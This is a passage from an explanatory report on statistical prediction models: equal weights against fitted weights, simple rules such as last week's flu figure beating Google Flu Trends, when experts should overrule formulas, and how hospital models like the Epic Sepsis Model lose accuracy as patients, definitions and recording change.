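Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. The 0.19 in the last row is the least reliable figure, since it compares the admissions committee's ratings with outcomes for only 23 of the 111 students. The individual results include hardly any exceptional judges. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, five beat equal weights and none beat fitted weights.

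For the column headed "Formula imitating the judge", researchers fitted a weighted sum to each judge's predictions and used it in the judge's place. In all four comparisons, the formula did better on average than the judge it imitated. One explanation was that it applied the judge's policy more consistently. To test this, Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, keeping only the direction of each factor correct. The random weights did about as well as the imitations in the study of neurosis and psychosis and in the one with Illinois judges, and better in both Oregon studies. The judges had therefore contributed mostly the knowledge of whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction.

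Weights matter so little here because different weighted sums of the same factors tend to give similar results. If two factors, X and Y, are unrelated and on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though they give double weight to different factors. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as past grades and test scores might, the two sums correlate at 0.93. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the correlation between the sums falls to 0.5.

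Fitted weights also contain error because they are estimated from a limited number of cases. Suppose repayment depends on three unrelated factors with weights of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, each factor follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. A lender that uses a weight of 1 for all three adds 0.2² + 0 + 0.2² = 0.08 to its mean squared error. A lender that estimates the weights from n old loans adds 3/(n − 4) on average. With 20 loans, that is 0.19, more than double the error added by equal weights. Fitted weights become more accurate than equal weights at 42 loans, or 14 per factor, and with 1,000 loans they add only 0.003.

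Dawes gives a similar rule of thumb, based on simulations and theory, that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The results in the table roughly follow this rule. Fitted weights did clearly better in the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 78 patients per factor, and worse in the study of grades, which had nine students per factor. For a modern lender with 100,000 old loans, a shortage of cases is no reason to use equal weights.

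A lender might still need equal weights if conditions change. Suppose the three true weights change from 1.2, 1 and 0.8 to 0.8, 1 and 1.2. A lender that had learned the old weights perfectly now adds 0.4² + 0 + 0.4² = 0.32 to its error, while equal weights of 1 still add only 0.08. More old data would not help, since the lender had already estimated the old weights without error. Equal weights do well here because they lie between the old weights and the new ones.

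But equal weights give no such protection if a factor's effect reverses, as income's did in the recession example. If the first true weight changes from 1.2 to −1 and the other two stay the same, the learned weights add 4.84 to the error and equal weights add 4.04, so both sets are nearly useless. Dawes's case for equal weights depends on knowing whether each factor raises or lowers the outcome. His evidence also comes from new students and patients much like the earlier ones, so the claim that equal weights hold up when the context changes is supported more by algebra than by his data.

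A 1980 study of American law schools comes closer to testing whether a formula still works in a new setting. It used college grades and an admissions test to predict students' results at 82 schools over three years. Each school could use the weights that had fitted its own students the year before, or the average weights for all schools. Dawes and colleagues report that weights partway between the two generally predicted new results better than either. One school's past data are noisy and may be out of date, but the average ignores how that school differs from the others.

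Some rules go further than equal weights and ignore most of the factors. Take The Best, a rule for choosing between two options, checks factors in order of reliability and decides by the first one on which the options differ. If four yes-or-no factors have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, later factors cannot reverse the decision, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1). Katsikopoulos and colleagues explain that a regression whose weights have this pattern cannot be more accurate than Take The Best.

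They also describe a rule that doctors treating young children with pneumonia should give a certain kind of antibiotic only if the fever has lasted more than two days and the child is over three. The rule correctly identified 72% of the children at high risk of the infection in question, compared with 75% for a regression-based scoring system. Because the scoring system used the same two factors, the comparison shows that doctors can combine them crudely and still identify almost as many high-risk children. It doesn't test whether two factors are enough. The rule was meant to avoid needless prescriptions, but these percentages don't show which method avoided more of them.

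### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends estimated what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrive with a delay, and Google hoped that searches would reveal outbreaks sooner. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Engineers went through 50 million search queries, selected 45 and combined them in a weighted sum. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, and in a test on the following season its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

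In 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the outbreak of swine flu. Google expanded the model to about 160 search variables, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts that in February 2013 *Nature* reported that the model's estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google updated the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed it in 2015.

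Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has a single factor and no weights to estimate. The rule predicts that this week's share of visits that are for flu will equal the CDC's latest figure, from the previous week. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten US regions.

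The CDC later revises its figures, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly worse data than this test used. With the figures as first released, the rule had an error of 0.27 and Google had 0.42. A regression that used the same single figure, but fitted two parameters to past data and updated them every week, had an error of 0.24, so a little fitting helped when the latest figure was less reliable.

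The single factor that beat Google's model of about 160 factors was last week's flu figure, which is unusual because it is a recent value of the quantity being predicted. Google had chosen not to use it, and *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the 2013–14 season, partly blames that choice for the model's errors. Not every one-factor rule predicts well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested the figure from the same time in the previous year, and its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice Google's.

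The search terms failed in several of the ways that this report has described:

- The training data contained high flu in winter and low flu in summer, so the model underestimated swine flu when it spread in the summer of 2009.
- News about flu made healthy people search for it, and the factor came to measure curiosity as well as illness. *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014), which looked at four large overestimates in developed countries, concludes that search data become less reliable the more people's searches depend on social influence.
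- Google kept changing its search engine. Lazer (2014), in *Mistaken Analysis*, writes that the company assumed a constant relationship between searches and flu while the technology changed, which made the weights stale.

*Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) attributes much of the model's error in 2011–12 to its loss of accuracy over time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that the model's first two versions got worse the longer Google used them.

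Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, explains the rule's success better than Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who credit its simplicity. The rule adapts quickly when the level of flu shifts. Suppose flu normally accounts for 2% of visits and then jumps to 5% and stays there. A model built around the old average is 3 points too low every week until someone refits it. The rule is also 3 points too low in the week of the jump, but the next week it predicts 5%. Nobody needs to know why flu rose, because the latest figure already includes the effect of every omitted factor.

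The rule's drawback is extra noise. If last week's figure was high by chance, the rule carries that error into this week's prediction, which doubles the variance of the random error. The rule also lags behind any steady trend. If cases double every week, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, it always predicts half the true number. Castle therefore warns against using it while an epidemic is growing exponentially.

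A complicated model can adapt too. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and Kennedy, 2014) reports that three-week-old CDC data predicted flu better than Google's model did, but that continually recalibrating the model and combining it with delayed CDC data gave substantially better results than either source alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) combines past flu figures with search data in this way and reports better results than the last version of Google Flu Trends. The searches still contained information about flu, but Google's model was not regularly corrected against actual flu figures.

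Businesses use a similar rule for customers. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm told researchers they counted customers as active if they had bought something in the last nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, while a statistical model fitted to earlier purchases misclassified 27% and 25%. The two methods tied at an online music retailer. Here too, the single factor is a recent value of what the firm wants to predict.

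The invented lender cannot easily copy these rules because its outcomes arrive months late. Last month's default rate reflects loans the lender approved under earlier conditions, and it does not show which of today's applicants will repay.

### The broken leg

In his 1954 book, Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. As Recht retells it, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows this lowers the probability to almost zero, and is surely right.

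The table cannot match the observer because it has no column for broken legs. Adding one wouldn't help if the professor had never broken a leg before, because the new column would get zero weight, like the lender's question about payment holidays. The observer doesn't need past cases, since even someone who has never met the professor knows how a broken leg disrupts a person's plans. A person can also recognize other rare events when they happen, such as an arrest or the birth of a child, but no list of factors could cover them all in advance.

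Meehl accepted that experts may notice such facts, but not that noticing them makes experts more accurate overall. An expert who says "this one is different" is making a prediction, and one can count how often such predictions come true. Meehl advised ignoring the expert's exceptions if they turn out to be less accurate than the table's predictions for the same cases.

The danger is that people will overrule a prediction for reasons that, unlike a broken leg, are irrelevant. If the professor goes to the cinema on 900 of 1,000 Fridays and stays at home on the other 100, ten of them because of a broken leg, always predicting the cinema is right 900 times. An observer who overrules that prediction only on those ten Fridays is right 910 times. If the observer also overrules it on 50 Fridays when the professor looks tired, and tiredness has no bearing on whether he goes, he will still go on about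 45 of them and the observer's total will fall to about 869. About a dozen such false alarms would cancel the benefit of spotting all ten broken legs.

The more accurate a formula is, the more accuracy people lose when they overrule it for irrelevant reasons. If a formula is right nine times out of ten, exceptions made for such reasons are wrong nine times out of ten. For yes-or-no predictions, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if more than half of the exceptions are right.

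### People who could improve on a rule

Dawes and colleagues describe experiments in which people received a rule and could depart from it. In a 1986 experiment, participants had to say which of two baseball players had won his league's most valuable player award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following the rule every time would have given 14 right answers, but the participants averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

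An earlier experiment gave clinical experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis with a personality test. The rule was also right about 70% of the time, and the experts were less accurate. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this arrangement in only a few settings. Neither experiment changed the conditions under which its rule had worked, so participants had no chance to improve on the rule by noticing that it had stopped working.

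Dawes tested for "broken legs", unusual facts that should override a formula, in admissions to the University of Oregon's psychology department. The department wanted to screen out weak applicants with a formula based on grades and test scores. On past data, the formula could have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee had considered and rejected, without losing anyone it had accepted. Dawes then told his colleagues that they would see only the applicants who passed the screen, but he also gave them anyone below the cutoff who seemed to have a special strength that the numbers missed. The committee did not notice, and it rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission.

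Dawes and colleagues explain that for every applicant below the cutoff with a particular strength, there was another above it with a comparable one. A special talent stops looking like a reason to overrule the formula once someone checks how many other applicants have it. The test showed that the formula's cutoff agreed with the committee's opinion. It didn't measure applicants' later success, so it can't show that the rejected applicants would have done badly.

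People may also overrule a formula because its mistakes are easy to see. A hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because "it made obvious errors", although Dawes knew of no psychologist who had ever done better. A patient whom the formula misclassifies is memorable, but the extra errors made without it are spread over many patients and become apparent only when someone counts them.

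### Parole in Pennsylvania

The 1993 chapter by Dawes and colleagues opens with data from real parole decisions in Pennsylvania. An interviewer read each prisoner's file, met the prisoner and made a recommendation to the parole board. Of 743 final decisions in 1977 and 1978, all but one followed the interviewer's recommendation, and 84.7% granted parole. The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or breaking the terms of their parole.

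The interviewers' ratings hardly predicted which parolees would fail, with no correlation above 0.06. A formula with three factors (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year) had a correlation of 0.22, which is also weak and leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. The interviewers did worse than the formula even though they had the same background facts as well as an interview. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the seriousness of the crime had a correlation of 0.27 with the interviewers' ratings of how violent a person might become, and 0.45 with a single yes-or-no factor, past heroin use.

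These interviewers had no formula to overrule, so the data show only whether meeting a prisoner reveals useful facts that a short list leaves out. For the prisoners whom the board released, it apparently did not.

The follow-up excludes the prisoners whom the board refused to release, and these are the cases where an interviewer might have spotted a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that the formula leaves out. If an interviewer kept a prisoner inside because the prisoner had threatened to attack a witness, the decision was probably right, but it cannot raise the correlation among those who were released. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics would need a new excuse of this kind for every study, with no data to support any of them. This is a reasonable defence of the general pattern, but it doesn't solve the problem in Pennsylvania, where the excluded cases bear directly on whether people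 can spot exceptions.

A study of violence on a psychiatric ward has a related problem. Staff took precautions with patients they expected to become violent, so a correct warning could look like a false alarm if the precautions worked. Similarly, the asthma patients in the pneumonia records looked safe because staff had treated them as high-risk.

### When a person knows more than the formula

Experts do better than a formula when they have a useful factor that it lacks. In a 1989 study, an intensive care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a standard scoring system. The doctor had examined the patients, taken their histories, and seen their laboratory results and X-rays. In another medical study from the same year, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula. Dawes and colleagues point out that the examinations may have revealed valid predictors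 that the formulas lacked. They found no study in which an expert outperformed a formula while having less information, and they report that formulas consistently did better when both had the same data.

Doctors' advantage over the scoring system may not last. By 1991 a new version, APACHE-III, had predicted better than doctors which intensive-care patients would leave hospital alive. Dawes and colleagues recommend putting whatever the expert notices into the formula, including a general impression such as how much an interviewer liked someone. The data will then show whether the impression predicts anything.

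Organizations can also average a model's forecast with a manager's. A 1990 study of business forecasts found that managers had inside information which the models lacked, and it recommended "50% model and 50% manager". Averaging lets the manager shift the model's forecast but not overrule it. A mistaken hunch then does less damage, but a real exception that the model misses, such as a broken leg, also gets only half the weight it deserves.

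An expert's advantage over a formula depends on how often the fact missing from the formula occurs, and a change of context matters most when it changes that frequency. Among the applicants with a score of 72 in the earlier example, 2% default if their employer is still in business and 20% if it has closed. In this example, a loan officer knows which firms have closed and refuses their employees, and each default costs the lender ten times what it earns from a good loan.

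In an ordinary year, ten of 1,000 such applicants work for a firm that closes. Refusing them prevents two defaults and turns away eight good borrowers. Since a default loses as much as ten good loans earn, this is worth 2 × 10 − 8 = 12 good loans to the lender. In the pandemic year, 300 of the 1,000 work for a firm that closes. Refusing them prevents 60 defaults and turns away 240 good borrowers, which is worth 60 × 10 − 240 = 360 good loans.

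Suppose the officer also sees imaginary broken legs and refuses another 50 applicants, all with secure employers, because of something in their manner. That prevents one default but turns away 49 good borrowers, a net loss equivalent to 39 good loans. Overall, the officer's interference loses the lender the equivalent of 27 good loans in the ordinary year but, even with this habit, gains it 321 in the pandemic year.

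| | Ordinary year | Pandemic year |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose employer has closed | 10 | 300 |
| Gain from refusing them, in good loans | 12 | 360 |
| Loss from 50 needless refusals | 39 | 39 |
| Overall effect of the officer | −27 | +321 |

Studies from ordinary years could find that people make decisions worse by overruling a formula, and still be a poor guide to a year in which an omitted factor has become common. But to improve on the formula in such a year, a loan officer must know the relevant fact and have good grounds for thinking it matters, and experience of ordinary lending supplies neither. An officer who has never seen a lockdown can work out that a waiter at a closed restaurant may lose his pay, but probably can't judge whether the waiter's chance of default is 5% or 50%.

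A short list of factors would not have solved this problem, because the lender still would not have known which employers had closed. Short lists suit a lender that has few old loans per factor, or one whose factors keep predicting in the same direction while their exact weights drift. They also suit a forecaster who learns the latest outcome within days. Once closures are common, the lender can ask every applicant about them and record the answers, along with the officer's reason for each refusal. The lender must still make some loans, perhaps small ones, to applicants whose employers have closed in order to learn how many of them repay. Until those loans come due, the lender has only the officer's estimate of how much weight to give the new factor.

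## Observation of prediction models in hospitals

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient got worse, while a lender waits months to learn the outcome of a loan. Hospital computers also keep the measurements, alerts and treatments from those days. Researchers can therefore count the mistakes a model made on real wards before and after something changed.

Finding out why the count went up is harder. The inputs may have changed, or their relationship to the outcome, or what staff record. People also often disagree about who had the disease, so a model can appear to fail because its evaluators define the disease differently from its builders.

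### An alarm that followed the doctors

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model meant to detect sepsis early. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a regression with fixed weights, much like the invented lender's score. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data among its factors. The software recalculates each patient's score about every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a cutoff. Epic recommended a cutoff of 6.

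*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time, which is where an alert could have helped most.

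Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 in Michigan. The gap is a poor measure of how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital, because the definition of the outcome changed too. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted, so its figure is a good guide to how useful the alerts were there. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined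 the onset of sepsis differently.

In a later evaluation of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, the model's performance depended heavily on when its scores were taken. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

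The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who thinks a patient may have sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the model uses those orders as inputs. The orders are a proxy for what the doctor noticed at the bedside, so they predict sepsis well, but the doctor already has that information. A weight on antibiotic orders also stays accurate only while doctors order antibiotics for the same reasons, just as the weight on asthma in the pneumonia records depended on how doctors treated asthma patients.

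The first version performed similarly in two county emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer and colleagues followed it through 145,885 visits in 2023. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers report that the model caught 14.7% of cases within six hours, but this figure excludes 1,703 sepsis cases in which the alert came at some other time. Including them lowers the share to about 10%.

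Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences probably contributed to the poor result, since most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and most of those used to develop the model probably were not. But they report only how often each group had sepsis, not how accurate the alerts were for each group. Another possible explanation is that Epic built the model with a different definition of sepsis. The study can't separate these explanations or show that the model had ever worked better on patients like these.

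### The alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts there and at hospitals in New York, Boston and St Louis. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

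| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The drop in patient numbers therefore explains less than half of the rise in the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as sicker.

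The inputs had clearly changed, but the study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the relationship had changed too. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, since more than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in the first wave went on to intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work against viruses, so even a correct score could have prompted the wrong action.

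### A second version, and hospitals that differ

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026) reports that the new version uses 66 factors, which Epic selected from 900 candidates. They include vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses, nurses' assessments and, as in the first version, the drugs that staff have given. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using this version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

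*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. The old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on these patients, and the new version did better at all four systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
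|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

When the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors' first sign of suspicion, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on the doctors than the old one, but the labels still depend on them. The study used Sepsis-3, a common research definition under which a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics. If nobody noticed the infection, the patient counts as healthy, and an alert for that patient counts as false.

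A cutoff that works in one hospital can be wrong for another. A cutoff score of 14 identifies 60% of sepsis cases at the Michigan hospital, while at Emory a cutoff of 37 identifies the same share. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss patients or give its nurses too many alerts. Even with each hospital's own cutoff, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

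Much of the difference in AUC between hospitals may come from their mix of patients rather than from stale weights. A model gets a higher AUC when many of the patients without sepsis are easy to distinguish from those with it, such as people with sprained ankles. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version, trained on local patients, at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits, about two thirds of which ended with the patient being sent home from the emergency department, but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The model was the same for both groups, but the admitted patients were more alike and so harder to rank.

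This probably helps explain an earlier result from nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients, which would be an effect of changed inputs. The relationship between the inputs and sepsis could also differ. Chemotherapy, for instance, lowers the white blood cell count, so a cancer patient with a serious infection may not show the usual rise. Comparing whole hospitals can't separate these two effects.

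It is also unclear which of Epic's changes made the second version better. The company changed the model type, the factors and the definition of sepsis, and added local tuning. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without tuning at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the four tuned systems. This suggests tuning wasn't the main reason for the improvement, though the patients were different.

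In their study, which is still a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues also question how researchers calculate such figures. The usual method takes one score per patient, typically the highest score before onset for a patient with sepsis, but a nurse at the bedside doesn't know when onset will be. When Tuttle and colleagues instead took the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for individual scores over the same eight hours. The model Dutta and colleagues tested was trained locally, which may explain part of the gap, but Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, so a model that gives high scores early benefits less from this method than from pooling all the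 hours.

The choice of definition can matter as much as a change of hospital. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Based on Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

If a hospital switched from the Medicare-based definition to the CDC's, the AUC would drop by 0.09 even if its patients, staff and software stayed the same.

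### Ten years in intensive care

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the AI tools they use. It lists new coding practices, new laboratory equipment and different patients among the reasons a model may get worse over time. Because few hospitals check, much of what researchers know about ageing models comes from old records, where they can train a model on earlier data and test it on later data.

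Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested prediction models on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 to make four predictions, each four hours after the patient arrived, and then applied them to later patients, up to 2017–2019. Sepsis predictions worsened most, with the AUC falling by 0.090. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case than it did in 2008–2010. Predictions of long stays also got worse, while predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator changed less.

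This is an extreme test, since few people would defend leaving a model untouched for most of a decade, and no hospital relied on these networks. It does show that models can age differently even when the hospital, years and training method are the same, as one model aged badly and others hardly aged.

Networks trained on records from 2017–2019 did better on those years than networks trained on all records from 2008 to 2016, by as much as 0.071 in AUC. The newer records therefore still contained predictive information that the older networks used wrongly or not at all. The older networks probably did not do worse only because the newer patients were harder to rank, as sicker patients are.

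This could have happened in several ways, including a change in treatment or recording while the patients' illnesses stayed the same. Nearly every factor was a yes-or-no mark for whether a certain diagnosis, drug, test or range of values appeared in the record. If the hospital replaces one drug with another, the mark for the old drug stays at "no" and the new drug has no weight, like the lender's question about payment holidays.

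The outcome may also have shifted. The team used the Sepsis-3 criteria, so if doctors became more sparing with antibiotics, fewer patients would count as having sepsis. The recorded rate did fall, from 12.7% to 10.6%, but that doesn't show whether the patients or the doctors had changed. The model's drop in performance of 0.090 is no larger than the difference Dutta and colleagues got by changing the definition. A loss of this size can therefore have causes other than the model's age, though the comparison doesn't show that a definition caused this one.

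### Surgery in the first wave

*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm et al., 2024) examined how the sudden change brought by the COVID-19 pandemic affected models that predict whether surgical patients will die in hospital. The study used 102,666 surgical cases from a German university hospital between June 2014 and December 2019. An automated program built 269 models that made predictions from information known before the operation. The researchers then tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and on 2,251 from April and May, during the first wave.

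They used two measures, AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve. The second is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all possible cutoffs. About 1% of the patients died, so flagging people at random would score 0.01 on this measure. The table shows the average for each kind of model, with relative changes.

| Kind of model | AUC before | AUC in first wave | Change | Precision-recall before | Precision-recall in first wave | Change |
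|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.94 | 0.90 | −3.9% | 0.19 | 0.08 | −57.7% |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.85 | −5.0% | 0.09 | 0.07 | −26.3% |
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.86 | 0.81 | −6.3% | 0.19 | 0.07 | −60.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.88 | −5.4% | 0.24 | 0.07 | −72.1% |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 0.84 | −6.3% | 0.14 | 0.05 | −62.2% |
| Combination of several models | 0.95 | 0.91 | −4.7% | 0.26 | 0.09 | −65.9% |

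Neural networks lost slightly more AUC than any other type of model, and XGBoost lost the most on precision-recall. The combined models' AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, while their precision-recall score fell by about two thirds. A hospital that watched only the AUC would probably have thought little of the decline. The random forests lost the least on precision-recall, but their score was low to begin with. The plain regression ended up almost level with the combined models, although there was only one regression model, which is too few to conclude much from.

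All of these results depend on the 22 deaths in the first-wave group. Kagerbauer and colleagues report that the losses in performance were highly significant for four of the six kinds of model, but their test treated each model as a separate observation, even though all the models were tested on the same 22 deaths. The result shows that the models got worse together on these patients, but gives little idea of how they would have done on another 2,251.

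Many of the input factors had changed, including those that the best models of every kind relied on. The median age had risen from 56 to 58, and the typical patient had three consultations before surgery instead of two. Staff had ordered blood for 38% of patients, up from 27% in the training years. With so many training cases, a statistical test will detect even small differences, so the number of significant changes isn't alarming in itself.

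The first-wave patients looked riskier on several of these factors, yet about 1% of them died, as before. If the factors had still been related to death in the same way, one would expect more deaths. Perhaps some factors no longer indicated the same risk. For example, a consultation would be a weaker sign of danger if doctors had begun to request more of them as a precaution. But 22 deaths among 2,251 patients are compatible with a true death rate of about 0.6% to 1.5%, so the study could have missed a real increase and can't show whether the relationship changed.

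Data recording had also changed, apparently without harming the predictions. A standard score of the patient's general health was missing for 30% of the training cases but only 16% of those from early 2020, and the models did at least as well on the early 2020 patients as on the cases held back from training. The different kinds of model relied on quite different factors, with only eight ranking among the 100 most important in the best model of every kind. All the kinds of model still lost accuracy, so in this case neither a particular choice of factors nor the large number available (2,775) protected the predictions.

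Kagerbauer and colleagues had tried to make the models more robust in advance. They put the numerical factors on a common scale, trained only on the last six months of data, or gave older data less weight. None of these methods prevented the loss. The last one is a weak test of whether giving older data less weight helps, because the team describes multiplying the factor values in older records by a fraction, which distorts them. The usual approach keeps the values unchanged and gives older cases less influence on the training.

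### Models that held up

Some models lost little performance over the same period. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed six of them, which predicted delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two other German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. The community hospital's models were trained on records up to 2017 and the specialist centre's on records from 2017 and 2018. The researchers tested both sets on records from the years up to 2021.

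The AUC did not differ significantly between years for any condition at either hospital. At the community hospital, for example, it was 0.898 for kidney injury in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic. These results seem to contradict the surgical study, but a decline limited to April and May would have less effect on the AUC for a whole year. Only about 2% of patients had sepsis, and even fewer had delirium at the specialist centre, so a significance test could also have missed a modest decline.

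The predicted risks of sepsis and delirium drifted away from the rates at which patients were diagnosed, while those for kidney injury stayed accurate. The researchers took the sepsis and delirium diagnoses from hospital discharge codes but identified kidney injury with standard clinical criteria. The drift may therefore reflect changes in coding more than changes in patients. An analysis of the benefits and harms of acting on the predictions found no significant change over the years.

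Before these models were trained, clinicians removed factors that usually appear only after the disease has begun or a doctor suspects it, as well as unrelated tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. Epic's first version lacked this precaution. A model without such factors is less affected when doctors change their habits. This is a plausible reason for the stability, but nobody tested it by training a second set of models with those factors left in. The researchers also considered periods of mislabelled cases when choosing the training years, which protected the models from one kind of recording change. Some of the team work for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company, so an independent replication would be useful.

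Dutta and colleagues also found no decline in Epic's second version, but they followed it for less than six months, in a year without a shock. The German test was much longer and included the pandemic. Its weakness is that it relied on discharge codes, which do not record when a condition began. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues therefore could not separate alerts that came before sepsis or delirium from those that came afterwards, and they counted both as correct. Epic's first version also looked accurate, with an AUC of 0.87, when evaluators included scores from after doctors had begun to act.

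## Reported failures outside hospitals

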